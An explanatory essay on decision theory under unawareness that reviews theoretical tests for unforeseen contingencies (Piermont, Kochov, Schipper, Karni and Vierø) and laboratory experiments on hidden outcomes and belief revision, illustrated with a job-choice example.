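The new action can't account for the rise from 3 to 6, since it is worth only 2 to him in that state. To include it in a complete contract, the employer would have to pay him for giving up possibilities that he can't name. That would reduce the employer's expected payoff from 3 to 2.5, so the employer doesn't mention the action, although both would gain if he used it without asking for more. An observer could look for the same pattern by mentioning an option and checking whether the price of being bound rises by more than the option could be worth. But the price could also rise because hearing of one new language taught Hal something about the market for the two he already knows.

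### When the test misses a gap

A naive Hal will happily sign a plan and name a price of zero, so the test doesn't detect his unawareness.

The test can also miss a suspicion. Suppose Hal believes that there is a better phone somewhere but doesn't expect to hear of it within six months. He still won't know of anything better than the phone in his plan when he buys, so the plan is acceptable to him. The same is true if he is sure that the phones he hasn't heard of are worse than those he knows about. His suspicion makes him refuse the plan only if he thinks he may discover something better before it takes effect. An agent that doesn't expect to discover anything new would therefore behave the same way as one that believes its list is complete.

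### Other reasons to refuse every plan

An agent may also pay to delay without suspecting that she is unaware of anything, and this possibility is more serious for anyone who wants to use refusal as evidence. The theorem assumes that a plan can depend on anything the agent will know when the time comes, but whoever carries out a real plan may not be able to check whether a condition holds. Mara might want to take B only if her future manager turns out to be a decent person. She would know after a few meetings, but no court could settle the question. If she can't put the condition in a contract, she may pay to wait even though she has thought of everything. Piermont acknowledges that the fear of unenforceable contracts has the same effect as introspective unawareness, because in both cases the agent can't write a plan that is sure to match the choice she would have made herself.

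The same difficulty arises when Mara expects to discover her own tastes. In Piermont's formal language, a plan can depend on the agent's own preferences, so she could write "take B if I find that I'd rather live in the city". Since nobody else can see what she has found, a friend who carried out the plan would have to take her word for it, and she would in effect be making the choice herself at the end of the month.

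That suggests a simpler offer. Mara lists every job she can think of and may choose freely from the list at the end of the month, provided that she gives up every job that isn't on it. Her doubts about the manager and about city life give her no reason to refuse, because she can still act on whatever she learns. She should object only if she thinks something better might turn up outside the list. Piermont proves a related result for fully aware agents with Kreps's kind of preferences: no menu is strictly better than a given finite menu if and only if the given menu contains just the options that some acceptable plan uses. However, asking someone to give up unlisted options may make her consider for the first time that she has missed some.

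Some people also like to keep options they will never use. Koida's framework can describe an agent who values adding an option to a menu even though her private ranking already puts something on the menu above it. Such an agent might refuse to sign away unknown jobs only because she dislikes giving up options.

Plans also take effort to write. If Hal's choice depends on three yes-or-no questions, his plan has to cover eight cases, and with ten questions it has to cover 1,024. If he waits, he has to work out only the case that arises. He might pay $40 to avoid an evening of filling in cases, and his report would look the same as that of someone who suspects there is a third phone. The closed list helps here too, since he has to write down the options but not what he would do with them.

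### Thinking about news that has not arrived

Even a short plan requires the agent to imagine a piece of news and work out what she would believe if she received it. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) tested how well people do this. Their 450 online participants saw two bags of blue and orange balls and knew how many of each colour were in each bag. A computer picked one of the bags, with equal chances, and drew a ball from it. Participants then said how likely the ball was to have come from each bag, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a £2 bonus.

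One group saw the ball before answering. A second group answered before seeing it, once for a blue ball and once for an orange one, as in a contingent plan. A third group also answered in advance, but for only one of the colours.

People who had seen the ball missed the correct probability by 7.2 percentage points on average. Those who answered for both colours in advance missed it by a further 2.4 points, and those who answered for one colour by a further 4.0. People who answered for both colours spent 46 seconds on each task, against 27 for those who had seen the ball, so rushing doesn't explain the difference. Of the 38 academic economists Aina and colleagues surveyed before the experiment, only one predicted that thinking ahead would make people less accurate.

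The size of the effect depended on the bags. When the two bags mirrored each other, with 85% blue balls in one and 15% in the other, the two colours were equally informative, and people who considered both in advance were about as accurate as those who had seen the ball. When one colour was more informative, the error of those who considered both was 3.3 points higher. In about 14% of these lopsided cases, people gave a pair of answers that would have made sense only for mirrored bags. News about jobs is probably more like the lopsided bags. Mara might learn a good deal from a bad reference for B's manager but very little from a good one.

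Errors like these can put the wrong instruction into a plan. Suppose Mara will accept B if she is at least 75% sure that it will survive the year. Seeing good accounts would make her 77% sure. But when she imagines those accounts a month before seeing them, she is only 73% sure, so she plans to turn B down even if the accounts are good. If she waited and saw good accounts, she would accept B, even though she already knew about every job and every kind of news when she made the plan.

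That affects Piermont's test only if she notices. If she trusts her answer, she believes the plan does exactly what she would do on the day, so she names a price of zero. If she knows she is bad at imagining news, she has a good reason to pay to wait, and an observer could mistake this for a suspicion that she is unaware of something. The experiment gives mixed evidence on how much people notice. Participants who answered for one colour in advance found the task more challenging than those who had seen the ball, but the groups did not differ in how unsure they were of their answers. Aina and colleagues measured this for only one pair of bags, and for that pair thinking ahead made no significant difference to accuracy.

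These participants had an easier job than Hal does. They knew that only two colours were possible, and they didn't have to think of the cases themselves. Someone who also has to list the cases may leave some out by mistake, and may expect to. This expectation is close to suspecting that she is unaware of something, though she may only be worried about forgetting things she knows.

### What a laboratory test would need

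No one seems to have published a laboratory run of Piermont's test. One of the nearest experiments, *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, tests whether exposure to unawareness changes how people value a lottery. It measures their attitude to risk, not whether they would refuse a contingent plan.

In the laboratory, a positive price alone would prove little, because many fully aware people might name one. The experimenter would need a comparison group whose plans were equally difficult to write but who had no reason to suspect that they had missed an option. Both groups could plan how to choose a gift card a week later, depending on the same few facts that they would learn before then. One group would see every card in advance and be guaranteed that there would be no others. The other would list the cards that they expected a shop to have, and could make their plans depend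 on which of those were in stock. If effort, distrust and difficulty reasoning about hypothetical news affected both groups equally, any extra amount that the second group demanded would be due to cards that they hadn't thought of.

The experimenter would have to word the instructions carefully. If they told the second group that the shop might have cards they hadn't thought of, the experiment would measure a suspicion that the instructions had created. If they didn't mention this possibility, some people in the group might never think of it, and would name the same price as the people with the guarantee.

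## How can unforeseen events be told from events with unknown odds?

Suppose B also has a loyalty scheme for new staff, and Mara values it much less than the recruiter does. She may dislike not knowing the odds of getting the money, or the payments may depend on events she hasn't thought of, such as a sale of the firm. If the scheme pays out on a single date, her choices can't show which explanation is right, because a cautious person bets the same way in either case. Kochov separates the two explanations by spreading the payments over several dates so that they add up to the same total whatever happens.

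### A total that never changes

Somebody tosses a bent coin in period 1 and again in period 2, and nobody knows how likely it is to land heads. Kochov compares two actions, R and L. R pays $10 in period 2 if the first toss is heads and $10 in period 3 if it is tails. L also pays $10 in total whatever happens, but its payments depend on more distant events. In a simple version, L pays in period 3 if the second toss is heads and in period 4 if it is tails. Suppose for now that Mara doesn't mind when she gets the money.

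If she foresees both tosses and knows what each action pays, both actions are worth $10 to her, whatever she believes about the coin. If p is the chance that the second toss is heads, L's expected payment is $10 × p + $10 × (1 − p), which is $10 for every p. The worst-case rule therefore values L at $10, and under the unanimity rule she is indifferent between L and $10. So if she values R at $10 but L at only $8, unknown odds can't explain the $2 difference.

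Kochov's explanation is limited foresight. Mara knows that something will happen after the first toss but can't say what, so she guards against the details. Let h_t be what an action h pays in period t, and let A be an event that she foresees. The payment she perceives is

(Φh)_t(A) = min{E_p[h_t] : p in C_A},

where C_A is a set of distributions over the details inside A. She adds up the perceived payments and applies the worst-case rule to the events she does foresee.

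The discount arises because she takes this minimum separately for each period. Suppose that, in her most cautious view, L's period-3 payment has a 40% chance of arriving, and so does its period-4 payment. She counts $4 for each and values L at $8. She doesn't see that whatever cancels one payment triggers the other. R depends only on the first toss, which she foresees, so she counts the full $10 whichever way it lands. Kochov concludes that she foresees the first toss only if she correctly values every bet on it that has a constant total, not just R.

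Anyone who has just heard a toss described can foresee it, so a real test has to offer L without spelling out its terms. Kochov mentions buying a dividend-paying share, where the observer knows what the share will pay in every state but the buyer may not. B's loyalty scheme could work the same way. Suppose B pays £10,000 in year three if it is still independent, and otherwise its new owner pays £10,000 in year four. If Mara has only a general idea of the scheme, each payment looks uncertain to her, although one of them will always arrive.

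### Working backwards from the last toss

The standard models of choice over time are recursive, meaning that they calculate what an action is worth today from what it will be worth at each point the agent could reach next. Kochov proves that such a model can't produce the discount on L if it meets these conditions:

- Consequentialism: if two actions will pay the same from now on, whatever happens, they are equally good now.
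- State independence: the agent ranks sure payments in the same way at all times and in all circumstances.
- Dynamic consistency: if one action will be at least as good as another at every point the agent could reach next, it is at least as good now.

However the second toss lands, L is then a sure $10. By dynamic consistency, L is therefore already worth $10 to Mara just before that toss. The same reasoning shows that it is worth $10 before the first toss.

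This reasoning doesn't depend on how she handles unknown odds, so the result covers the main recursive models of ambiguity aversion, including one by Epstein and Schneider and one by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. It also covers recursive models of people who like to hear news early, so impatience to learn how the second toss lands doesn't explain the discount either.

Some theories of ambiguity are not recursive. *Ambiguity and awareness* (Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin, 2019) explains that a theory without ordinary probabilities must give up consequentialism or dynamic consistency, or restrict the preferences it allows. An agent in a non-recursive theory may change her plans simply because the odds are unknown. But she would still value L at $10 if she applied the worst-case rule to its total.

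Grant and colleagues share Quiggin's view that unknown odds come from limited awareness, so an agent's set of priors shrinks when she thinks of a new possibility. If Mara only learns a fact, such as that B had a good quarter, she instead updates each distribution in her set by Bayes's rule and may still have a range of odds for the bonus. This model doesn't contradict Kochov's result, because its agents choose only among actions whose payments depend on things they have thought of, so L would not be one of their options.

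### The discount disappears

Suppose that Mara sees the second toss coming once the first has landed. Her values for the two actions are then:

| Action | Before the first toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| L | $8 | $10 | $10 |

Someone could buy L from her for $8 just before the first toss, knowing that she would want $10 for it right after, however the coin landed. She may learn something from the first toss about how bent the coin is, but that can't explain the change in her price, since the odds never affected L's total.

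In Kochov's model, the agent revises her plans only when something she had not foreseen gives her a reason to. An observer can therefore also identify the events she foresees by finding those on which she keeps to her plans over time. Kochov proves that this method and the discounts identify the same events, which confirms a conjecture by Kreps. In practice, a change of plan is weaker evidence than a discount on L, because people also change their plans when they give in to temptation, when their tastes change, or when they react to unknown odds in one of the ways that recursive models exclude.

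### Impatience and bad arithmetic

L pays later than R, so Mara might value it less because she dislikes waiting. Kochov's example assumes that she doesn't mind waiting, but his formal model allows for impatience by replacing equal totals with streams of payments that she finds equally good. If she regards $10 in period 3 as equal to $11 in period 4, L should pay $11 when it pays in period 4. The observer would then compare L with a sure $10 in period 3, not with cash today. Using the same payer and dates for the sure payments also removes the effect of any general worry that the payer will be bankrupt by then.

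She may also foresee both tosses but fail to add up the payments, and instead assume the worst for each date separately. In the simple version of L, we can use R to check this, because each action uses one toss to decide between two dates. If she values R at $10, she can do the sum. In Kochov's own example, L's distant payments offset nearer uncertainty, so the sum is harder. She might discount L because of that difficulty, or because she dislikes complicated investments. Either explanation could still hold if the discount disappeared, since L becomes simpler as the tosses land. To test for this, an experimenter would need a version of R with as many branches as L and equally unknown odds, but with everything decided early. If people valued this version at $10 and still discounted L, complexity would be a poor explanation.

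Kochov also assumes that Mara can rank every pair of actions. He sets aside people who don't know all their options so that he can study how people see events. But if Mara foresees both tosses and can't decide how much she minds waiting from period 3 to period 4, she might be unable to rank L against $10. Swapping the default would show whether this is the reason, as it did with the ticket on the red ball.

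### Unforeseen or misunderstood?

Piermont objects that Kochov's method identifies misinterpretation rather than unawareness, because the events Mara supposedly missed are built into the actions she ranks. In the loyalty scheme, for example, she may have thought of a sale but not know that the new owner would still owe her £10,000. The argument that L must be worth $10 assumes that she both foresees the events and knows what the action pays in each of them. A discount shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false.

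The same problem affects attempts to infer people's view of the world from how they react to news. Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, describe an investor in a firm that will pay a dividend and then close. The dividend is $4 a share if demand is strong and the firm expands to meet it, $2 if demand is strong but the firm doesn't expand, and $1 if demand is weak. Mid-year profits are low if demand is weak or if the firm is spending money to expand.

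At the start of the year, the investor pays for an option that is worth something only if the dividend is $4. But after a report of low mid-year profits, she will pay no more than $1 for a share. No probability of expansion fits both choices. She wouldn't have bought the option if she gave expansion no chance, but if she gave it any chance, she would pay more than $1 for the share after the report. She seems not to realise that low profits can be a good sign, though she plainly knows that a $4 dividend is possible. Minardi and Savochkin say that a coarse view like hers could come from unawareness, but also from limited mental capacity, the effort of reasoning in more detail or a deliberate decision to ignore some of the uncertainty.

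In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020) use bets on statements such as "the value of the stock exceeds $10" to work out how a person interprets a problem, even if her interpretation is logically unsound. For example, someone who pays more for a bet on that statement than for the same bet on "the value of the stock exceeds $8" has missed that the first implies the second. An observer can detect this mistake without knowing what the stock will do. But the bets can't show that she had never thought of a statement, because offering her a bet on it brings it to her attention.

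Piermont also objects that any conclusion about Mara depends on the observer's own view of the world unless the observer fully understands what the actions pay. Even then, the method can't identify anything about a person who is aware of more than the observer. Suppose Mara values the scheme less because she has noticed that a new owner could close B down before year four and avoid paying. The recruiter, who hasn't noticed this, concludes that she lacks foresight.

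These objections weaken the claim that a discount reveals an unforeseen event, but unknown odds still don't explain the discount. If the scheme's total is constant and Mara passes the checks for impatience and arithmetic, she has missed something about the scheme. The recruiter should go through its terms with her, since telling her how often firms like B change hands would not help.

### Someone who has never thought of the event

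Kochov (2018), in *A behavioral definition of unforeseen contingencies*, explains that unforeseen events still affect an agent's choices because she knows her picture of the future is incomplete and guards against what might be missing. A naively unaware agent doesn't suspect that anything is missing, so detecting her unawareness requires a different test.

Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, proposes a test for unawareness based on an event and its opposite. An event is null for an agent if changing what an action yields in that event never changes how she ranks the action. Schipper proves that, under his assumptions, an agent is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its opposite are null. Someone who thinks the event is impossible doesn't meet this condition, because she is sure the opposite will happen and cares what she gets if it does.

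In his example, a buyer can acquire a firm under any of three contracts, which differ only in small print about a possible lawsuit. The firm is worth 100 to her. Under contract 1, she pays 20 if there is a lawsuit. Under contract 2, the seller bears that cost. Under contract 3, the seller also bears the cost, but she pays the seller 20 if there is no lawsuit. The last row of the table adds a buyer who uses the worst-case rule and considers every probability of a lawsuit from 20% to 80% possible.

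| Buyer | Contract 1 | Contract 2 | Contract 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has never thought of a lawsuit | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Is sure there will be no lawsuit | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Doesn't know the odds of a lawsuit | 84 | 100 | 84 |

A buyer who dislikes unknown odds would pay up to 16 to have contract 2 instead of either of the other contracts, while a buyer who has never thought of a lawsuit would pay nothing.

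The observer must know which event to ask about and must write it into the contracts, so the test itself may make the buyer aware of the lawsuit. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023) describes a debate in which one reply is that offering someone a choice doesn't automatically make her think of everything its consequences depend on. She may well miss a clause on page 40 of a contract. But a buyer who knows all about lawsuits and doesn't read page 40 would also treat the three contracts as equal.

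Schipper considers the case where a contract does make the buyer think of the lawsuit. The buyer might prefer f to g and g to h, and then, after reading h, prefer h to f. If the observer offers f and g again, she should choose g. A cycle that occurs once and doesn't repeat therefore suggests that she was unaware of something, though it doesn't show what. A full test of the theory would be harder because, as *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) notes, some of the choices it needs would require people to become unaware of an event again after the experimenter has mentioned it.

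### A price on "none of the above"

An agent who suspects that something is missing may be willing to bet on it. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds an outcome called x, meaning "none of the outcomes I know of". The agent can't describe x, but everyone can check afterwards whether something new has turned up, so a bet on it can pay out. For the same reason, an action may promise x as a prize only in states where a discovery is made.

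In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines and knows of two possible outcomes, success and failure. Doctors have prescribed the old medicine for years, and she is sure it has no other outcomes. The new one has done better in trials, but it might have a side effect that nobody has imagined.

Suppose success is worth 1 to her and failure 0. She gives the old medicine a 60% chance of success, and the new one a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of failure and a 10% chance of x, an unknown effect. An observer can find the last figure by offering her a prize if something new turns up, and asking what known chance of the same prize she would like equally well. If she is indifferent between the medicines, 0.7 + 0.1 × u(x) must equal 0.6, so u(x) is −1. She therefore considers an unknown effect as far below failure as success is above it. These bets can distinguish a small chance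 of an important discovery from a larger chance of a minor one, which Piermont's price for being bound by a plan couldn't do.

The calculation assumes that she has a single probability for x. If she dislikes unknown odds, she will undervalue a bet on a discovery, and the observer will underestimate how likely she thinks a discovery is. The observer could detect this by also offering her the opposite bet, because the two probabilities she reported would add up to less than 100%.

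Asking about x may also create the suspicion that the observer wants to measure. Karni and Vierø therefore describe a sign that doesn't mention x. Suppose the patient would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but chooses to take the old one. If she thought success and failure were the only possible outcomes, taking a medicine would be the same to her as betting on its success, with the results of success and failure as the payoffs. She should then choose the new medicine, however she deals with unknown odds. The mismatch suggests that she has some further outcome in mind. But that outcome could be something ordinary that the observer has left off the list, such as having an injection she dislikes. Piermont similarly complains that the observer must know exactly which outcomes the agent is aware of before the analysis starts.

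Assigning one value to everything unknown may also be too simple. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, points out that someone may expect good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from it in warfare. An observer who assigned the same value to both would find her choices irrational, though they make sense to her. Bets can't fully solve this problem, because the observer can check whether something new has happened but not whether she expected it to feel good or bad.

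### Expecting to be wrong again

Grant and Quiggin suggest that such a suspicion might come from induction. An agent who has often met things she hadn't foreseen can infer that she will meet more, though she still can't say what they will be. The agent in Halpern and colleagues' main model never draws this conclusion.

In the version of the theory that Karni and Vierø summarise, the agent sorts her options by whether she thinks they are open to good surprises, bad surprises or none. She ranks every option open to good surprises first, then those with no surprises, then those open to bad ones. She compares ordinary outcomes only between options in the same group, and she attaches no probability to a surprise. The observer has to know which options she considers free of surprises, and this may be no easier to find out than what she is unaware of.

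The two theories differ on whether a raise could persuade Mara to choose B. Suppose she thinks that B could bring bad surprises and A could not. If she sorts her options as Grant and Quiggin's agent does, no ordinary salary will persuade her. If she thinks as Karni and Vierø's patient does, and treats the unknown at B as a 10% chance of losing £50,000, an extra £5,000 makes up for it.

Her history could matter too. If her last two employers changed her job in ways she had never imagined, reasoning by induction should make her warier of B, even though she has learned nothing about its bonus. An experimenter could test this by surprising some people in one task and seeing whether they become more cautious in an unrelated one with the same stated odds. If unknown odds in the second task were their only difficulty, the surprise in the first should make no difference.

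## What happens in experiments where people are not told all the outcomes?

If two surprising employers can make Mara warier of a third, hiding outcomes from people in one laboratory task should make them more cautious in the next. Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015) tested this with 508 people at Maastricht University in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*. Each person in the main groups made 32 choices between a lottery and a sure payment. The lottery stayed the same for the first 16 choices. It usually paid €6, €8, €10 or €14, but the player could also lose €1 or €20, or win a Twix chocolate bar.

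One group of 104 people saw all seven outcomes and their probabilities. Another 100 saw the outcomes without the probabilities. A third group of 106 at first saw only the four ordinary prizes and knew that the list was incomplete. A missing outcome appeared on a participant's screen once they had drawn it. Otherwise, the €1 loss appeared from the sixth choice, the Twix from the eleventh and the €20 loss at the sixteenth. All three groups then faced the same 16 new choices, in which each lottery had two prizes with known odds.

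### Does the caution carry over?

People who had been given full information took the later lotteries 9.6 times out of 16 on average, compared with 9.2 for those who had not been told the odds and 8.9 for those who had not been told some of the outcomes. The groups differed more in which lotteries they took. Mengel and colleagues estimated how much a lottery's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out its prizes are, discouraged people from taking it. This effect was about 50% larger after unknown odds than after full information, and about 90% larger after hidden outcomes. The hidden-outcome group avoided lotteries with widely spread prizes but took those with narrowly spread prizes more often than the other groups did.

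In further groups, tripling the variance of a fully described first lottery had no effect on later choices, so the caution didn't come just from facing more risk. A hidden €20 gain, used in place of the hidden €20 loss, still made people more sensitive to spread than full information did. But its estimated effect was only slightly larger than that of unknown odds (0.19 against 0.15, each with a standard error of about 0.05), so it is unclear whether hidden outcomes do more than unknown odds when the biggest surprise is a gain.

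Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, expected a similar effect but didn't find it. Their 437 participants at the University of California, Davis, valued one lottery before and after making 16 choices involving a second lottery, which paid $0, $8, $14, $20 or $25. A control group saw everything about the second lottery, and another group saw every payment but not the odds of the lowest two. Three other groups saw only the top three payments. One knew that exactly two were missing, one knew that some were missing but not how many, and one had no hint that any were missing.

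Ma and Schipper stated how likely the listed payments were relative to each other. Stating their probabilities would have given the last group a hint, because they wouldn't have added up to 100%. When somebody drew a hidden payment, a red message beginning "Surprise!" appeared and the payment was added to the list.

They report no significant effect of any treatment, but their estimates show that among people who chose consistently both times, the change in valuation after unknown odds differed significantly from the change in the control group. The unknown-odds group had only about 22 such people, and the difference may be due to chance. Only about a third of all participants chose consistently both times, so the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

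Ma and Schipper suggest that people in Maastricht had got used to seven outcomes and so suspected that the later two-prize lotteries had hidden ones. But the instructions had ruled this out, and the two probabilities added up to one. Someone who feared a hidden loss should also have avoided the narrowly spread lotteries, which the hidden-outcome group took more often than the other groups. The suggestion also can't explain the effect of unknown odds, because the group with unknown odds had seen the same seven outcomes as the full-information group.

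The results may conflict less than they seem to. In Maastricht, the difference between the groups reversed at a standard deviation of about €3.80, just under half of the average prize, and near that point all the groups chose in much the same way. The Davis lottery had a standard deviation of 38% of its average prize, which may have been too close to the reversal point to show a difference. Repeating the Davis experiment with several lotteries, some with small standard deviations and some with large ones, could settle this.

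### Choosing while the outcomes are still hidden

A carry-over effect is only indirect evidence about deferral. The first 16 choices in Maastricht are more relevant, because the hidden-outcome group made them without knowing all the outcomes. Mengel and colleagues write that this group took the sure payment more often overall, but their estimates don't support this. The coefficient they cite applies to a sure payment of zero, which nobody was offered. The actual payments ran from €5.40 to €8.40, and for 10 of the 16 amounts the estimates imply that hidden outcomes made people more likely to take the lottery.

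| Sure payment | Typical chance of taking the lottery, full information | Typical chance, some outcomes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| €5.40 | 97% | 91% |
| €8.40 | 6% | 32% |

The group with hidden outcomes reacted less to the sure payment and did not generally switch to it, perhaps partly because the four prizes they could see looked good, averaging €9.50. The small drop in lottery choices at a sure payment of €5.40 is more interesting because every listed prize was larger than that, so unknown odds on those prizes could not explain a refusal. Anyone who turned down the lottery at that payment before learning of the €1 loss must have been careless or worried about an unlisted outcome. But the drop almost vanishes when Mengel and colleagues compare this group with the other two combined, so it is weak evidence of such a worry.

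In Albarrán, Alonso and colleagues (2025), *An experiment on outcome uncertainty*, people were more optimistic about lotteries, and valued them more, when they knew less about the prizes. In the experiment, 279 students in Alicante valued 50 lotteries over four prizes: €0, €15 and two amounts in between. One group knew the two middle amounts. Another knew only that a computer had drawn them at random from the whole numbers between 1 and 14. A third knew the range and which amount was larger, but not how the experimenters had picked them. On average, the groups valued the lotteries at about €6.50, €7.10 and €7.60 respectively.

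This doesn't overturn Ellsberg's result, because his subjects saw a known urn beside an unknown one, while nobody in Alicante could choose between a lottery with known prizes and a similar one with hidden prizes. Albarrán and colleagues cite Craig Fox and Amos Tversky, who found that people were averse to ambiguity when they compared clear bets with vague ones, but not when they valued vague bets on their own. Mara can make a comparison because she knows what A pays, so she may be more cautious than the students in Alicante were.

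When Albarrán and colleagues fitted a model to each student who wasn't told the amounts, about half were optimistic and a quarter pessimistic. They also consider a shortcut in which people guess the two missing amounts and then treat the guesses as facts, which leaves them nothing to find out and so no reason to wait. The estimated share of choices made this way is about 40%, but the confidence interval runs from 0 to 100%, so the experiment can't show how common the shortcut is.

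### How much room do people leave for the unknown?

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, measured how much probability people reserve for outcomes they haven't seen. In the first of two experiments, 344 students in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn. Each ball carried a prize of 80 or 190 tokens. The students then stated how likely each prize was, and the two figures didn't have to add up to 100%. Anything left over was the probability they had implicitly kept for other prizes.

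The experimenters had warned 193 of the students that they might add balls with other values at any point. Only 6 of these students gave figures that added up to less than 100%, which left room for other prizes. So did 4 of the other 151, who knew that the urn contained exactly two prizes. The experimenters then showed the students a second urn containing a new prize and emptied it into the first. After that, 27 of the warned students and 17 of the others left room for still more prizes. Some of these answers were probably mistakes, since 8 students in each group gave figures that added up to more than 100%.

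The students' answers may understate how many of them left room for the unknown before it surprised them, so they may be weak evidence that introspective unawareness rarely makes people defer. The question seems to have been about the balls in the urn at that moment, while the warning was about balls that might be added later. A student could have expected an addition and still have answered 40% and 60%. Warned students asked for 135 to 138 tokens on average to sell a draw from the urn, and the others asked for 110, which suggests that the warning had registered.

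Becker and colleagues conclude that people viewed the unknown with more hope than fear. They add that sellers tend to ask more for uncertain prospects anyway, perhaps because they think about what they might give up. Only the unwarned students knew how many prizes there were, so the warning was not the only difference between the two groups. The price gap therefore shows that the difference in information mattered, but it doesn't show that anyone suspected an outcome they couldn't imagine.

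The result is very different when people are asked directly about outcomes they haven't seen. In the second experiment, 174 participants at the University of Warwick drew marbles one at a time from virtual urns of 100. After each of 30 draws, they estimated how many marbles there were of each colour they had seen, and how many of any other colour. Their estimate for other colours started high and fell as they went on. Each draw lowered it by about 0.7 marbles when the number of colours seen was held fixed, and each new colour lowered it by about 8. About a third of participants still expected another colour after the last draw.

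Asking people about unseen colours probably raised their estimates for them. When a fourth colour turned up, people's estimate for it plus their new estimate for unseen colours came to more than twice their earlier estimate for unseen colours. They had given the new colour a share without much reducing their estimate for the colours still unseen. How much people allow for unknown outcomes thus depends on whether they are asked about them and on how the question divides up the possibilities.

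The Warwick experiment also tested whether surprises lead people to expect more surprises. Some participants began with a two-colour urn and others with a four-colour urn, but the reserves in the later urns followed the same course in both groups. This does not support the idea that people reason by induction from past surprises to future ones. Perhaps participants saw no reason why one urn should be like the next. The pandemic also stopped the experiment at 174 people, short of the planned 300.

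Even a tiny reserve can make someone wait. If Mara sees a 1% chance of discovering a job worth £20,000 more to her than B, waiting is worth £200, so she would pay £100 for another month. In a survey she might round that 1% down to zero. Someone else who puts 20% on unseen colours may be sure that none of them would change her decision. So the size of people's reserves doesn't show how often suspicion causes them to defer. The first experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that, in a simple task, people seldom report a reserve unless asked.

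### What a discovery does to the old odds

The title of that paper refers to a rule for revising beliefs that Karni and Vierø proposed. When somebody thinks of a new possibility, she takes some probability away from the old ones, but in proportion, so that their relative odds stay the same. For any two old possibilities s and t, with probabilities π₀ before the discovery and π₁ after it,

π₀(s) / π₀(t) = π₁(s) / π₁(t).

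Suppose Mara thinks a good year at B is twice as likely as a bad one. She then realizes that the owner might sell the firm, and she gives this a 10% chance. Under reverse Bayesianism, she now puts 60% on a good year without a sale and 30% on a bad year without a sale, which is still two to one.

The students in Germany roughly followed this rule. On average, their estimates for both old prizes fell when the new one appeared, while the ratio between the estimates hardly changed. About a fifth kept the ratio exactly constant, and most of the rest changed it slightly, some up and some down. In one of the four groups, significantly more people moved it one way than the other (61 against 29), though the average change was tiny. The Warwick participants' ratios didn't change systematically either, despite their trouble with the reserve.

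In these experiments, the new prize or colour left the old ones in place. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, also study a situation in which the old regime may have ended. People eventually replaced their earlier view with a completely different one. So when the recruiter mentions a possible sale, Mara may add it to her list and otherwise think as before, or she may decide that she has misunderstood firms like B from the start. In the second case, the remark could make her wait longer.

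Mara's relative odds might change even if she was nearly sure of them. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) describes an agent who holds several views with different degrees of confidence and acts on the one she trusts most. Suppose Mara is 90% confident that good and bad years are equally likely, and 10% confident that good years are twice as likely. Once she thinks of a sale, the first view splits into ten versions that differ in how likely a sale is in good and bad years, and each gets 9% of her confidence. The second view has only one version, which keeps its 10% and is now the view she trusts most, so she switches from even odds to two to one. An observer might think she was reacting to news about B's prospects, although she has learned nothing about how B is doing.

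### Unaware, or unsure which prize?

People who are told that an outcome is missing may still be able to conceive of it. In the Alicante experiment, the two unknown amounts were whole numbers from 1 to 14, so students could have listed all 91 possible pairs. They faced ordinary ambiguity, about amounts instead of colours. The other experiments come closer to unawareness, to different degrees.

| Group | What people knew about the gap | What it most resembles |
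|---|---|---|
| Albarrán and colleagues, amounts hidden | Two amounts from €1 to €14 | Ambiguity |
| Ma and Schipper, number of payments known | Exactly two payments missing | Ambiguity about amounts |
| Ma and Schipper, number unknown | Some payments missing | Ambiguity, or introspective unawareness |
| Mengel and colleagues, outcomes hidden | Some outcomes missing, not necessarily money | Introspective unawareness, perhaps |
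| Ma and Schipper, no hint | Nothing | Naive unawareness, until the first surprise |

Mengel and colleagues acknowledge that a subject who knows the list is incomplete could, in theory, treat every outcome as possible and then choose as she would under ambiguity. They made a Twix one of the hidden outcomes to make this harder, because people can easily imagine losing an unlisted amount of money, but few would think of a chocolate bar. But the Twix came up in only 5% of draws, and the other two hidden outcomes were sums of money, so most of what people had to guard against was easy to imagine.

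Only the Davis group that got no hint began without any reason to suspect a gap, and even they could easily have imagined a payment of $0. Someone who trusts the list is certain that the lottery won't pay $0 and would presumably bet against it. Schipper's test for unawareness requires that neither the event nor its opposite affects her choices, so her mistake is closer to false certainty than to unawareness. The mistake also doesn't last long, because the two hidden payments came up in about a third of plays, and after one "Surprise!" she has good reason to expect another.

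To make subjects unaware of an outcome in a laboratory, experimenters have to withhold something that matters to them. Ma and Schipper don't consider this lying, since everything in their instructions was true, but they planned to keep those subjects out of later experiments in case the subjects no longer trusted instructions. They also doubt that omitting an outcome from a lottery can change someone's view of the world the way a war or a financial crisis does. Experiments like these may therefore be a poor guide to people whose whole idea of what could happen has just changed.

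### Adding a way to wait

None of these experiments let people postpone a choice. The closest option was in the Alicante experiment, where students also chose between pairs of lotteries, before or after valuing them, and could press a button to say they were indifferent and let the computer pick. They did this in 5.3% of choices when they knew the prizes, 3.0% when they knew how the computer had drawn the missing amounts, and 4.0% when they knew only the range and the order. Hiding the amounts made students slightly less likely to let the computer pick. This might mean that missing amounts don't cause much indecision, or that near-ties are harder to spot when two of the prizes are unknown. Students who wanted to learn the amounts first also had no reason to press the button, since doing so wouldn't have revealed them.

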